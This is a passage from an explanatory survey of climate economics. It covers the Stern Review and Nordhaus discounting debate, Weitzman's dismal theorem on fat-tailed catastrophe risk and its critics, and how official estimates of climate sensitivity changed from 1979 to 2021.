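The same damage therefore counts about 60 times as much under the Review's values as under Nordhaus's. η explains at least as much of this gap as impatience does, although most of the public argument was about impatience. The 5.5% rate fits only the early decades, because growth in DICE slows later. Nordhaus gave his working rate as 4%, which makes the dollar worth about 2 cents.

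Weitzman illustrated how this affects a decision with a policy that gives up 1% of output today to prevent a loss of 5% of output in a century. Because the economy grows in the meantime, the ratio of benefit to cost is 5 × e^(100(g − r)), where g is the growth rate and r is the discount rate. The ratio is 4.5 with the Review's values, so the policy easily passes a cost-benefit test, but it fails badly with the 5.5% rate and growth of 2%, which give a ratio of about 0.15.

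Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, tested the point in DICE. With the Review's values for ρ and η, the best carbon price for 2015 was about ten times higher than on his ramp. He then kept ρ near zero but raised η to about 3, so that the model again matched observed returns on investment. The price fell back to almost exactly the level of his ramp.

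### Ethics and market returns

The ethical case for a near-zero ρ is that a person's welfare does not matter less because they were born later. At ρ = 1.5%, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts 22% as much as that of someone living today. Ramsey thought such discounting indefensible. The Review set ρ at 0.1% rather than zero only to allow for the chance that humanity might not survive, which at that rate is about 10% over a century.

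Nordhaus made the opposing case in Nordhaus and Dyson (2008), an exchange of letters that followed the physicist Freeman Dyson's review of his book. Other investments had earned between 3% and 6% a year after inflation. A trust that earned 4% would need only $39,204 today to pay out $100 million in 200 years. If cutting emissions returns less than other investments, people could leave their descendants better off by investing in health, education or research into clean energy instead.

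This argument works only if people make those investments and leave the proceeds to their descendants. A generation that declines to cut emissions may spend the money on itself. Money may also be a poor substitute for what warming destroys, such as a coral reef or a low-lying country.

Nordhaus also argued that the Review's recommendations would require poorer people today to sacrifice for richer generations later, since the Review itself assumed that average income would rise from $10,000 to about $130,000 over two centuries. He imagined a small flaw in the climate that would cost 0.1% of consumption every year from 2200 onward. He calculated that, under the Review's discounting, people today should give up as much as 56% of one year's world consumption to remove it.

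One of the Review's authors replied in the same exchange that warming might leave some future generations poorer than people today, in which case the discount rate should be negative. Under the Ramsey rule, if consumption shrank by 1% a year, even Nordhaus's values would give a rate of −0.5%, and a dollar of damage in a century would count for about $1.65 today. This never happens in DICE, because its climate damages reduce output but the economy keeps growing. Discounting future harm because descendants will be rich therefore assumes that climate change will not keep them from becoming rich.

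Partha Dasgupta, an economist at Cambridge, accepted a very low ρ but objected to the Review's η. When η is 1, a loss of $100 to someone living on $10,000 is exactly as bad as a loss of $1,300 to someone living on $130,000. Dasgupta thought this far too indifferent to inequality and preferred values between 2 and 4. He also worked out how much people ought to save if they really held the Review's values. In a simple economy where investment earns 4%, the share is

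(r − ρ) / (ηr) = (4 − 0.1) / 4 = 97.5%

of output, which nobody would accept. With η at 3 it falls to 32.5%.

This calculation exaggerates the problem, because growth in that simple economy comes only from saving. When technical progress also raises incomes, the optimal saving rate in a standard growth model with the Review's values is about 30%. Dasgupta's point about inequality still holds. With ρ at 0.1%, η at 3 and growth at the Review's 1.3%, the discount rate is 4%, the same as Nordhaus's working rate. Someone who gives every generation equal weight can therefore favor a gradual start if they also care strongly about inequality and expect future generations to be richer.

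### Weitzman's verdict

Weitzman rejected the Review's values as well. He guessed that most economists would set ρ at 2%, η at 2 and growth at 2%, which makes the discount rate 6%. But he thought economists were far too confident about such numbers, and that admitting their uncertainty brought the answer closer to Stern's.

Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1.4% or 6%. A dollar of damage a century from now is then worth either 25 cents or a quarter of a cent today, for an average of about 12 cents. A single rate of about 2% gives the same value, well below the 3.7% midpoint. Over long periods the average depends mostly on the low rate, because the high rate reduces the value of distant damage to almost nothing.

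He applied the same averaging to the difference between safe and risky investments. US Treasury bills had returned about 1% a year and shares about 7%. If climate damage rises and falls with the economy, as in DICE and PAGE, economists should discount it at the higher rate. But much of the damage would fall on farming, coasts and natural landscapes, which depend little on progress in computing or medicine. If the benefits of abatement were only half linked to the wider economy, the right rate for a century ahead would be 1.7%. Overall, he suggested a rate of perhaps 2% to 4%.

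Weitzman's deeper objection was that both sides were arguing about the middle of the distribution of possible outcomes. He thought the Review's tone reflected fear of a catastrophe that its formal model did not capture. Using the projections of the time, he estimated a roughly 3% chance of more than 6°C of warming within a century. He saw spending on abatement mainly as insurance against such outcomes, and concluded that the Review might be "right for the wrong reasons." He later developed the insurance idea into his dismal theorem.

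Weitzman still did not recommend Stern's policy in 2007. He wanted governments to follow the ramp for a decade or two while funding serious research into early signs of catastrophe and into emergency responses. They could then make drastic cuts if these looked like the best choice. Unlike Nordhaus's ramp, this plan depends on option value. Weitzman acknowledged that waiting might have negligible value if the warning came too late or nobody could act on it, and said that only research could show whether this was so.

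### How the gap narrowed

Nordhaus wrote in 2011 that the discount rate was still the major open issue in estimating the social cost of carbon. A 2018 survey of more than 200 experts on discounting, by Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje, found a median long-term rate of 2%, which more than three-quarters of the experts considered acceptable. More than nine in ten would accept some rate between 1% and 3%, a range that includes the Stern Review's 1.4% but not Nordhaus's 4%. The median value of ρ was 0.5%, and the median η was 1.

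At a 2% discount rate, a dollar of damage in a century is worth 14 cents today, about halfway between Nordhaus's 2 cents and the Review's 25. But the survey was about risk-free projects, so it doesn't answer Weitzman's question of whether cutting emissions is a risk-free investment. It also shows only what experts think, which cannot settle an ethical question.

Nordhaus's results had meanwhile moved further from the UN targets, with the best path in the 2016 version of DICE reaching about 3.5°C in 2100. In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020), Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues kept the model's basic structure but corrected its carbon cycle and heat balance. They also updated its damage estimates, so that 3°C of warming cost 6.7% of output instead of 2.1%, and replaced Nordhaus's discounting with the range of views from the expert survey. With these changes, the best path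 stayed within 2°C under about three-quarters of those views and within 1.5°C under about a third.

Nordhaus and Lint Barrage published another version, DICE-2023, in 2024. The table compares it with the two before it, in 2005, 2010 and 2019 dollars.

| DICE version | Best price per tonne of CO₂ | Output lost at 3°C | Warming in 2100 on the best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | about $11 in 2015 | 2.5% | 2.6°C |
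| 2016 | about $31 in 2015 | 2.1% | 3.5°C |
| 2023 | about $59 in 2025 | 3.1% | 2.6°C |

After inflation, the 2023 version's carbon price for 2025 is about three times what the 2007 version implied for that year. It even exceeds the $25 to $30 starting price on the Review's stabilization path, although that price was also meant to rise. Warming in 2100 is the same in both versions despite the much higher price. A carbon price reflects what it is worth paying to prevent a tonne of emissions, while warming also depends on past emissions and the cost of cutting future ones.

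The discount rate still matters a great deal. With no further policy, DICE-2023 gives a social cost of carbon in 2020 of about $66, but a constant discount rate of 2% raises it to about $176. *Den klimaøkonomiske forskning* (Andersen 2025), a paper for the Danish think tank CEPOS, takes a range of 450 to 1,100 kroner a tonne (roughly $70 to $170) from the model. Even the bottom of that range is several times the price in the 2007 ramp.

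### Whether such models should choose the target

Stern eventually gave up on settling the question with such models. Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, argue that integrated assessment models cannot be used to determine how much warming the world should accept. They think some of the models' faults cannot be fixed. Maximizing average welfare requires a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and nobody has such a list for the worst climate outcomes.

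They think the models could handle other problems better, but only with much more work. These include damage that jumps at tipping points and unequal losses between rich and poor. The models also usually assume that every market except the one for carbon works well, so they leave out failures in research and finance and understate the benefits of changing whole systems such as cities and power grids.

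Stern and colleagues prefer a guardrail approach, in which governments first identify the warming that would risk extreme damage and then check whether they can stay below it at an acceptable cost. They believe governments chose the Paris targets this way. The approach avoids putting a price on catastrophe, but someone must still decide what cost is acceptable and how much risk is too much. Those decisions involve weighing the present against the future, as DICE does explicitly.

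It is harder to dismiss their complaint that plausible changes in the assumptions produce very different answers. Between 2007 and 2023, the optimal warming for 2100 in DICE rose from 2.6°C to 3.5°C and then fell back. Andersen concludes more modestly that the models can at least help us judge whether climate policy is in proportion to the damage. They are more useful for that than for choosing between 2°C and 3°C.

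Stern (2026) warned in *The Stern Review: 20 years on* that warming of 2°C to 2.5°C might trigger tipping points that scientists in 2006 had expected at 3.5°C or 4°C. He now considered some of the possible events so catastrophic that expressing them as a percentage of output seemed "spurious." He also noted that renewable electricity had become cheaper than fossil power in much of the world. A month later, in *The lessons of my 2006 landmark climate review matter more than ever*, he called the Review's conclusion that action costs far less than inaction "even stronger now." Cheaper technology and tipping points at lower temperatures support that conclusion, but they don't settle whether the Review was right to discount at 1.4%.

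### Policy below the ramp

Nordhaus never recommended doing nothing, though opponents of climate policy often cited him. In his 2008 letter he called for a worldwide price of $30 to $50 a ton of carbon, rising over time. The lower figure came from comparing costs and benefits alone, while the higher one also kept warming or carbon dioxide below levels considered dangerous. He wrote that everyone who took the problem seriously could agree that the current price of zero was too low. Murphy (2008) objected even to this modest proposal, using Nordhaus's own model in *Rolling the DICE* to attack the case for a carbon tax.

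The economist Paul Krugman, reviewing Nordhaus's 2013 book *The Climate Casino* in The New York Review of Books, noted that it called for an immediate, substantial carbon tax that would more than double by 2030. If every country took part and chose efficient policies, the best path would limit warming to 2.3°C. If not, the best achievable target could be close to 4°C. Krugman thought the proposal went so far beyond anything on the political agenda that, in practice, Nordhaus and the most hawkish activists were on the same side.

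Governments did much less than the 2007 ramp called for. In the 2016 version of DICE, Nordhaus represented existing policies with an average world carbon price of about $2 a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2015, compared with about $11 in the ramp. This average leaves out regulations and subsidies, which also reduce emissions. But the ramp assumed one price everywhere, and even in 2025, carbon taxes and permit markets covered less than a third of global emissions.

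In a working paper on the 2016 model, Nordhaus found that the slow start had raised the carbon price needed to meet international targets. He also found that governments were unlikely to hold warming to 2°C, even with ambitious near-term policies.

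## Weitzman's argument from catastrophic tails

Martin Weitzman complained in 2007 that Nordhaus and Stern were arguing about likely outcomes when the real danger lay in unlikely ones. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) put this complaint in mathematical form, showing that, under certain assumptions, a small and poorly known chance of catastrophe justifies paying an unlimited price to protect the future, however heavily people discount it. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. He later abandoned the infinite price but kept the argument that cutting emissions is a kind of insurance.

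### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution covers its extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution (the bell curve), probability falls exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme. In a fat tail it falls more slowly, as in the Pareto distribution, where doubling the size of an outcome always divides its probability by the same number.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared thin and fat tails by fitting a normal and a Pareto distribution to the same two judgments about climate sensitivity. These were a 50% chance that it is above 3°C and a 15% chance that it is above 4.5°C.

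| Climate sensitivity above | Chance with a fat tail (Pareto) | Chance with a thin tail (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 8°C | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

(Weitzman printed 0.3% for the thin tail at 8°C, but the curve he describes gives 0.03%.)

The probability of 10°C of warming is about 20,000 times as high under the fat-tailed curve as under the thin-tailed one. Ordinary outcomes provide little evidence about which curve is right, because the two differ most at extreme levels of warming that nobody has experienced.

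### How the price becomes infinite

The theorem uses a model with two periods, today and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption, after climate damage, is C. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to people who consume C, where η has the same meaning as in the Ramsey rule. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of their consumption as it was before the loss.

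Weitzman asks how much people should give up today to provide one certain extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer is

price = β × E[C^(−η)] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where β discounts future welfare, E is the average over all outcomes, and Y is the logarithm of C. When Y is 0, people consume as much as today, and when Y is −5, they consume 0.7% as much.

1. Suppose that Y follows a bell curve with a known mean and a known spread, s. The price is then finite. With η at 2, uncertainty multiplies it by e^(2s²), which is about 1.6 when s is 0.5, 7 when s is 1, 3,000 when s is 2, and 66 million when s is 3.
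2. In reality nobody knows s, so people must estimate it from n past observations. The data make a very large spread unlikely but cannot exclude it. For large s, its probability falls only as s^(−(n+k)), where k stands for the strength of what people believed before they saw the data.
3. To predict Y, people must average over bell curves of every possible width. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. Far from the center, its probability falls only as |Y|^(−(n+k)).
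4. The price adds up the value of an extra unit in each outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. In the bad tail the value grows exponentially while the probability shrinks as a power, and exponential growth always wins in the end. The sum is infinite.

More data pushes this result to lower levels of consumption but never prevents it. With η at 2 and n + k at 10, the product of value and probability shrinks until consumption has fallen to 0.7% of today's level, then grows without limit as consumption falls further. With n + k at 100, the product starts growing only when consumption is below a billionth of a trillionth of today's level.

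Weitzman's proof covers any distribution whose spread people have to estimate in this way, not just the bell curve. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) credits John Geweke with finding the infinite price in special cases and Michael Schwarz with proving that the tails are fat in general. Weitzman combined the two results and applied them to climate change.

### Putting a floor under consumption

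The infinity comes from outcomes in which people consume far too little to stay alive. Weitzman therefore set a floor on consumption at the level where society dies. He derived it from the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from the extra pay people demand for taking a small risk of death. He took this value, λ, to be very roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. With η at 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), or about 1% of today's consumption. He thought λ should be much higher for the loss of civilization, and a value of 1,000 lowers the floor to 0.1%.

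The price is now finite, but it depends heavily on λ. If q is the probability of a catastrophe that ends all life, Weitzman's equations imply that society should be willing to give up a share

qλ / (1 + qλ)

of its consumption to remove the threat, before any discounting.

| Chance of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
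| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |

In Weitzman's example, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and λ at 1,000, society would give up 83% of its consumption. He thought nobody could hope to know λ to better than a factor of ten. In the table, an error of that size in either λ or the probability can change that share from 33% to 83%. So replacing the infinity with a large finite number does not make the cost-benefit analysis reliable.

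### The odds of extreme warming

To show that the theorem mattered for climate change, Weitzman needed probabilities for the worst cases. He averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC had collected in 2007, which suggested a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C.

He then allowed for gases that would escape from thawing soils as the planet warmed, which most of these studies left out. They matter most when the climate is already very sensitive, because of the way feedbacks combine:

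S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

Climate sensitivity is given by S = 1.2°C/(1 − g), where 1.2°C is the warming from doubled carbon dioxide without any feedback and g is the strength of the feedbacks. Research by Margaret Torn and John Harte suggested that greenhouse gases released by warming would add 0.067 to g. That raises a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C if greenhouse gases doubled. He called the figures "wildly uncertain" and said they were not hard science.

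Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to averaging the upper limits of the 22 studies. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, their combined evidence is about as precise as the larger study alone, but the average of their upper limits is much too high. Weitzman had already answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the studies used different models and methods, so nobody could pool them like samples from one population. Even if the correction cut the 5% chance to 2%, he would still find that chance disturbing. Scientists have since narrowed the estimated range for climate sensitivity.

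Extreme warming affects the analysis only if it also does extreme damage. In 2011 Weitzman pointed out that the damage formula in DICE, extended to 10°C of warming, reduces output by only 19%. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Damage that mild would hardly affect the analysis even if the tail were fat. Nordhaus had not intended the formula for such temperatures. Weitzman cited a study which found that warming of 11°C to 12°C would expose more than half of today's population to heat that kills a resting person within hours.

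### Nordhaus on the theorem's conditions

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One condition is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. But real societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

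The infinite result also requires a tail that is fat enough for the degree of risk aversion, η. Nordhaus looked for evidence in the economic collapses of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods he examined, and by more than half in about 1%. Very deep collapses were rare enough that, by his calculation, the infinite result would typically require η to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. The tail was fatter among the deepest collapses, which lowers that threshold. National collapses are also an imperfect guide to a global one, because a ruined country can still trade with its neighbors and accept their aid.

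He also argued that the climate's past sets an upper limit on its sensitivity. Ice from Vostok in Antarctica records temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so simply comparing the two overstates how much warming the gas causes. Even that overestimate was only about 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, and Nordhaus proposed cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. A firm limit removes the infinity if damage at that temperature is also limited. Weitzman had already replied in his 2009 article that nobody knows how bad life would be at such temperatures, so the loss of welfare is still practically unlimited even if warming is not.

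Nordhaus's most practical objection was that the theorem leaves out policy, and the case for a policy depends on how much it reduces the risk. An infinite expected loss from asteroids, for example, is no reason to spend money if nobody can deflect the worst ones.

### Which criticisms survive

Millner sorted the criticisms into three kinds. Some critics say the theorem is irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis, some deny that the tails are fat, and others reject the utility function, the formula that turns consumption into welfare. He found only the objections to the utility function convincing.

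John Horowitz, Andreas Lange and Larry Karp were among those who thought the theorem irrelevant. They pointed out that an infinite price for the first extra unit of future consumption does not mean that people should give up everything. Once people have set aside a safe reserve, future consumption can no longer fall to zero, so the price of the next unit is finite. Millner answered that climate policy offers no such reserve, because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that some risk of catastrophe remains under a wide range of policies.

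He then worked out when expected welfare becomes infinitely bad in a model that includes policy. Suppose that consumption at high temperatures falls as T^(−γ) and the probability density of warming falls as T^(−g), where g now measures how thin the tail is. Welfare is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

DICE has γ = 2, and a well-known climate model by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker gives g = 2. With these values, welfare is finite only if η is below 1.5, and Nordhaus used 2. Weitzman's Pareto curve falls faster, with g at about 4. With that curve and η at 2, welfare is finite under the damages in DICE but not under the steeper damages Weitzman preferred, for which γ is about 6.7. Moderate risk aversion can therefore produce the dismal result, contrary to Nordhaus, but only with particular combinations of tail and damages.

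There is also some reason to doubt that the tail is fat. Weitzman's starting beliefs about s were reasonable, but another common and reasonable choice produces a thin tail. Climate sensitivity also describes warming after the oceans have fully adjusted, which takes much longer in a very sensitive climate. Warming by any given date may therefore have an upper limit even if sensitivity has none. But Millner noted that the infinity returns if consumption falls to zero at some finite temperature that the planet could eventually reach. He thought it absurd to assume otherwise, as the usual damage formulas do, because people would then still be consuming something when the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood.

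The utility function is a weaker point in Weitzman's argument. Millner showed that another standard function, in which total ruin is very bad but not infinitely bad, gives finite answers even with fat tails. Sufficiently improbable outcomes then no longer affect the choice between policies. The analyst still has to decide how bad ruin is. In one of Millner's examples, changing a single parameter of this function from 0.001 to 1 changed the price of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million.

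Surveys of what people would pay to avoid a catastrophe may not settle that question. Millner showed that if a planner adds up everyone's welfare, a tiny share of extremely cautious people can dominate the total. Weitzman and his critics also implicitly measured average welfare among the living, which makes little sense for a disaster that would kill many or all of them.

### Strong action without a fat tail

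A case for deep cuts does not need a fat tail. Pindyck made this argument in 2011 with a model that capped the value of an extra unit of consumption. Millner reports that with some caps, a thin-tailed risk was worse than a fat-tailed one. This could happen if the harm stops growing somewhere between 5°C and 10°C of warming. In Weitzman's figures, if greenhouse gases settle at 700 ppm of carbon dioxide equivalent, the thin-tailed curve gives a 29% chance of at least 5°C and the fat-tailed curve gives 25%, but the fat-tailed curve gives a higher chance of at least 10°C.

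Dietz and Stern (2014) also supported strong emissions controls, by a different route. They used DICE with a high pure rate of time preference, but made damage rise more steeply with temperature, let warming slow economic growth, and included uncertainty about the climate. Together these changes made strict emissions limits optimal in the model, rather than a gradual tightening.

Other catastrophes complicate the argument. Weitzman listed half a dozen threats that might rival climate change, including pandemics, asteroids, biotechnology and runaway computer systems. If each of them justified spending most of the world's income, the world could not afford to address them all. In 2015 Ian Martin and Pindyck showed that governments cannot judge such threats one at a time, because paying to remove one leaves people poorer and makes paying to remove the next a greater sacrifice.

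Suppose there are two threats, each with qλ equal to 1, and removing either one costs 40% of consumption. Under the formula, society would give up 50% of consumption to remove one threat, so each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself. But removing both costs 80%, and society would give up only 67% to do that. The best choice is therefore to remove one threat and live with the other.

Weitzman had argued in 2009 that other threats were no reason to ignore climate change, which he thought was the most worrying of them. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, and he estimated that a climate cataclysm within two centuries was about 10,000 times more likely than such a strike. That comparison relied on his estimate of a 1% chance of warming above 20°C.

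### From infinity to insurance

In 2011 Weitzman called infinity a "side show" that had distracted people from his main point that the results of cost-benefit analysis depend on guesses about extreme outcomes. He compared emissions cuts to fire insurance. If one adviser says a house needs no insurance because such houses rarely burn down, and an equally credible one recommends full coverage, the owner should not decide by flipping a coin, because losing an uninsured house costs far more than buying insurance that turns out to be unnecessary.

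With Weitzman's fat-tailed curve, the chance of at least 10°C of warming is 3.2% if greenhouse gases stabilize at 700 ppm and 0.8% if they stabilize at 500 ppm, so the stricter limit removes about three-quarters of that risk.

Weitzman (2013), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, went further and called the infinite result "absurd." He replaced the original proof with a model that has only two possible futures, a normal one and a catastrophe with probability p. Cutting emissions raises consumption by the same percentage in both. With η at 2, and with consumption in the catastrophe equal to a fraction c of its normal level, the possibility of catastrophe multiplies the social cost of carbon by

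(1 − p) + p/c

A 1% chance of losing half of consumption raises the social cost of carbon by only 1%. A 1% chance of losing 90% raises it by 9%, and a 1% chance of losing 99% almost doubles it. Weitzman still thought that fat tails could dominate the calculation, but whether they did was a very hard empirical question. He presented the theorem as a "cautionary tale" about ignoring extreme outcomes.

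### What tails imply about timing

Homeowners have to buy fire insurance before a fire. Climate policy may be different, because governments can respond to warning signs. A fat tail is a reason for more protection, but it is a reason for early protection only if people cannot recognize the danger and correct it in time.

The earlier worked example shows how the two are connected if the danger is changed to a 1% chance of a very large loss. Acting now still costs 10, and acting later still costs 15, which the government pays only if the danger proves real.

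| Loss if the danger is real | Cost of waiting if late action prevents all of it | Cost of waiting if late action prevents 99% | Share that late action must prevent for waiting to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 0.15 | 5.15 | 98% |
| 500,000 | 0.15 | 50.15 | 99.8% |

If late action works perfectly, waiting is always cheaper, however large the catastrophe. But the larger the possible loss, the more reliable late action must be to justify waiting. A government that might face the largest loss in the table should act now unless it is almost certain that a late response would work.

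Recognizing the danger may take a long time. Millner used a simple formula for warming after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide:

T(t) = S × (1 − e^(−K√t/S))

If K is 0.3, a climate with a sensitivity of 3°C warms by 1.5°C in the first 50 years, and one with a sensitivity of 10°C warms by 1.9°C. After a thousand years they have warmed by 2.9°C and 6.1°C. The slow response gives people more time before the worst effects, but it also makes it harder to see how bad those effects will be.

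Kelly and Tan (2013) are more optimistic about learning. In their model, people learn the exact sensitivity slowly but can soon rule out the highest values, because ordinary temperatures are evidence against a very sensitive climate. This helps a government decide whether it can relax its policy. It is less reassuring if the climate is very sensitive, because the government then needs to find out while it can still prevent the damage.

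Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed about whether a late correction would work. By Weitzman's account, Nordhaus and other critics ultimately relied on being able to wait, learn how bad the problem was, and then change course. Weitzman accepted that this would make sense for pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, which leave the air quickly. He thought that relying on it for carbon dioxide was closer to "an article of faith" than a scientific argument, though he allowed that whether people could learn enough in time was an open question.

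His main evidence was how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. In 2011 he cited calculations by Susan Solomon and colleagues of how its concentration would change if emissions stopped completely. From a peak of 800 ppm, it would fall to about 650 ppm after a century and 500 ppm after a thousand years, when about 40% of the excess over the preindustrial level would remain. Pindyck's simple model used a constant decay rate of half a percent a year, which would leave less than 1% after the same period, so it greatly understates how permanent the problem is.

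Weitzman saw a risk of wasting money on clean technology as well as a risk of building up gas that nobody could remove, and he thought climate change might leave more time for learning than a disaster from biotechnology. He therefore did not conclude that drastic cuts had to begin at once. In *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009), he compared late emissions cuts to turning an ocean liner away from a disaster. For this reason, he wanted serious research into geoengineering that could cool the planet quickly, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. He regarded it as an emergency measure with possibly nasty side effects, not a replacement for cutting emissions. If geoengineering worked, governments could respond to a late warning even though the carbon dioxide was still in the air.

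## Whether waiting settled climate sensitivity

Several of the studies that favored a gentle start assumed that governments would soon learn how serious the problem was. In Alan Manne's model, for example, the planner found out just after 2020 whether climate sensitivity was normal or 2.3°C higher. Scientists have published official estimates of climate sensitivity since 1979, so it is possible to check how much they learned and when.

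### The official estimates

In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust predictions of warming. The academy gave the job to nine scientists under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, relied mainly on five model results from two laboratories. The scientists took a lower bound of 2°C from one laboratory and an upper bound of 3.5°C from the other. They subtracted half a degree from the lower bound and added a full degree to the upper bound, because high clouds made the models less reliable there. This gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, based on what they called "at best informed guesses."

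| Year | Report | Range | Best estimate | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 1.5–4.5°C | near 3°C | no probability |
| 1990 | IPCC, first | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | no probability |
| 1995 | IPCC, second | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | no probability |
| 2001 | IPCC, third | 1.5–4.5°C | none | likely |
| 2007 | IPCC, fourth | 2–4.5°C | about 3°C | likely; very unlikely below 1.5°C |
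| 2013 | IPCC, fifth | 1.5–4.5°C | none | likely; very unlikely above 6°C |
| 2021 | IPCC, sixth | 2.5–4°C | 3°C | likely; very likely 2–5°C |

"Likely" means a chance of at least two in three, and "very likely" at least nine in ten. In 2013, after 34 years of research, the range was as wide as Charney's. The IPCC had raised the lower end by half a degree in 2007, but in 2013 it reversed that change and no longer gave a best estimate. The width of the range halved in 2021.

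Most of that narrowing came at the lower end, which rose by 1°C while the upper end fell by 0.5°C. The lower end mattered for policy because, in the 1992 study by Hammitt and colleagues, a government that wanted to stay below 2°C of warming could start gently only if climate sensitivity was somewhat below 2.5°C. The IPCC now considers a sensitivity that low unlikely. But by the time it reached that conclusion, carbon dioxide had risen from 334 ppm in 1979 to about 414 ppm, and the time for a gentle start had passed.

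The 2021 report could not rule out a sensitivity above 5°C, which is roughly where Manne's bad case lies if the normal value is 2.5°C to 3°C. So a real planner in 2021 still did not have the answer that Manne's planner received.

### Why the upper end resisted research

Weitzman's figures for thawing soils came from a formula for how feedbacks amplify warming. Warmer air, for example, holds more water vapor, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and warming melts snow and ice that reflect sunlight. If such feedbacks turn each degree of warming into a further f degrees, the initial 1.2°C from doubled carbon dioxide adds 1.2f, which adds 1.2f², and so on. Writing ΔT₀ for the initial 1.2°C, the total is

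ΔT = ΔT₀(1 + f + f² + …) = ΔT₀/(1 − f)

Roe and Baker (2007) used this formula in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* to explain why the high estimates persisted. In climate models, f typically averaged about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

| f | Distance from the average | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | −0.26 | 2.0°C |
| 0.52 | −0.13 | 2.5°C |
| 0.65 | 0 | 3.4°C |
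| 0.78 | +0.13 | 5.5°C |
| 0.91 | +0.26 | 13.3°C |

An error of 0.13 in estimating the feedbacks lowers the warming estimate by 0.9°C in one direction and raises it by 2°C in the other. An error twice as large lowers it by 1.5°C or raises it by almost 10°C. Even if scientists are equally likely to overestimate and underestimate the feedbacks, their estimates of warming will therefore have a long upper tail.

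Better measurement of the feedbacks also reduces uncertainty about climate sensitivity less than one might expect. The next table shows the formula's results for different standard deviations of f, with the average f kept at 0.65 and errors in f assumed to follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of f | Chance of 4.5–8°C | Chance above 8°C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 18% | 16% |
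| 0.13 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 5% | almost 0 |

Cutting the error from 0.30 to 0.10 nearly eliminates the most extreme outcomes, but slightly raises the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5°C and 8°C. That chance falls substantially only when the error is well below 0.1. The bell curve exaggerates the extreme tail because it allows values of f above 1, which would mean runaway warming. Roe and Baker found that the chance of a sensitivity just above 4.5°C was similarly hard to reduce when they used a distribution without such a tail.

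Clouds were the main obstacle. In one set of models that Roe and Baker used, clouds contributed an error of 0.11 to f, compared with 0.06 for snow and ice and 0.06 for water vapor and related effects. The squares of independent errors add, so clouds accounted for more than 60% of the total variance.

Roe and Baker predicted that the next IPCC range would not differ much from the one in 2007. They were right about 2013 but too pessimistic about the longer run. Under the formula, the likely range in 2013 corresponds to values of f from 0.20 to 0.73, and the 2021 range to values from 0.52 to 0.70. By 2021, scientists had removed about two-thirds of the uncertainty about feedbacks, but the top of the temperature range had fallen by only half a degree.

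### Why the range widened in 2013

By 2013, scientists were also estimating climate sensitivity from observed warming. According to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, these estimates centered on about 2°C, while models and studies of individual feedbacks pointed to the upper part of Charney's range. The IPCC widened its range to cover both.

The historical method compares the observed warming with the heating that caused it:

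S = F₂ × ΔT / (F − N)

*The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues), a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, gives 3.93 watts per square meter for the heating from doubled carbon dioxide (F₂), 1.29°C for the warming so far (ΔT), 2.72 watts for the heating from everything people have added to the air (F), and 0.79 watts for the heat still flowing into the oceans and the rest of the planet (N). These values imply a sensitivity of about 2.6°C.

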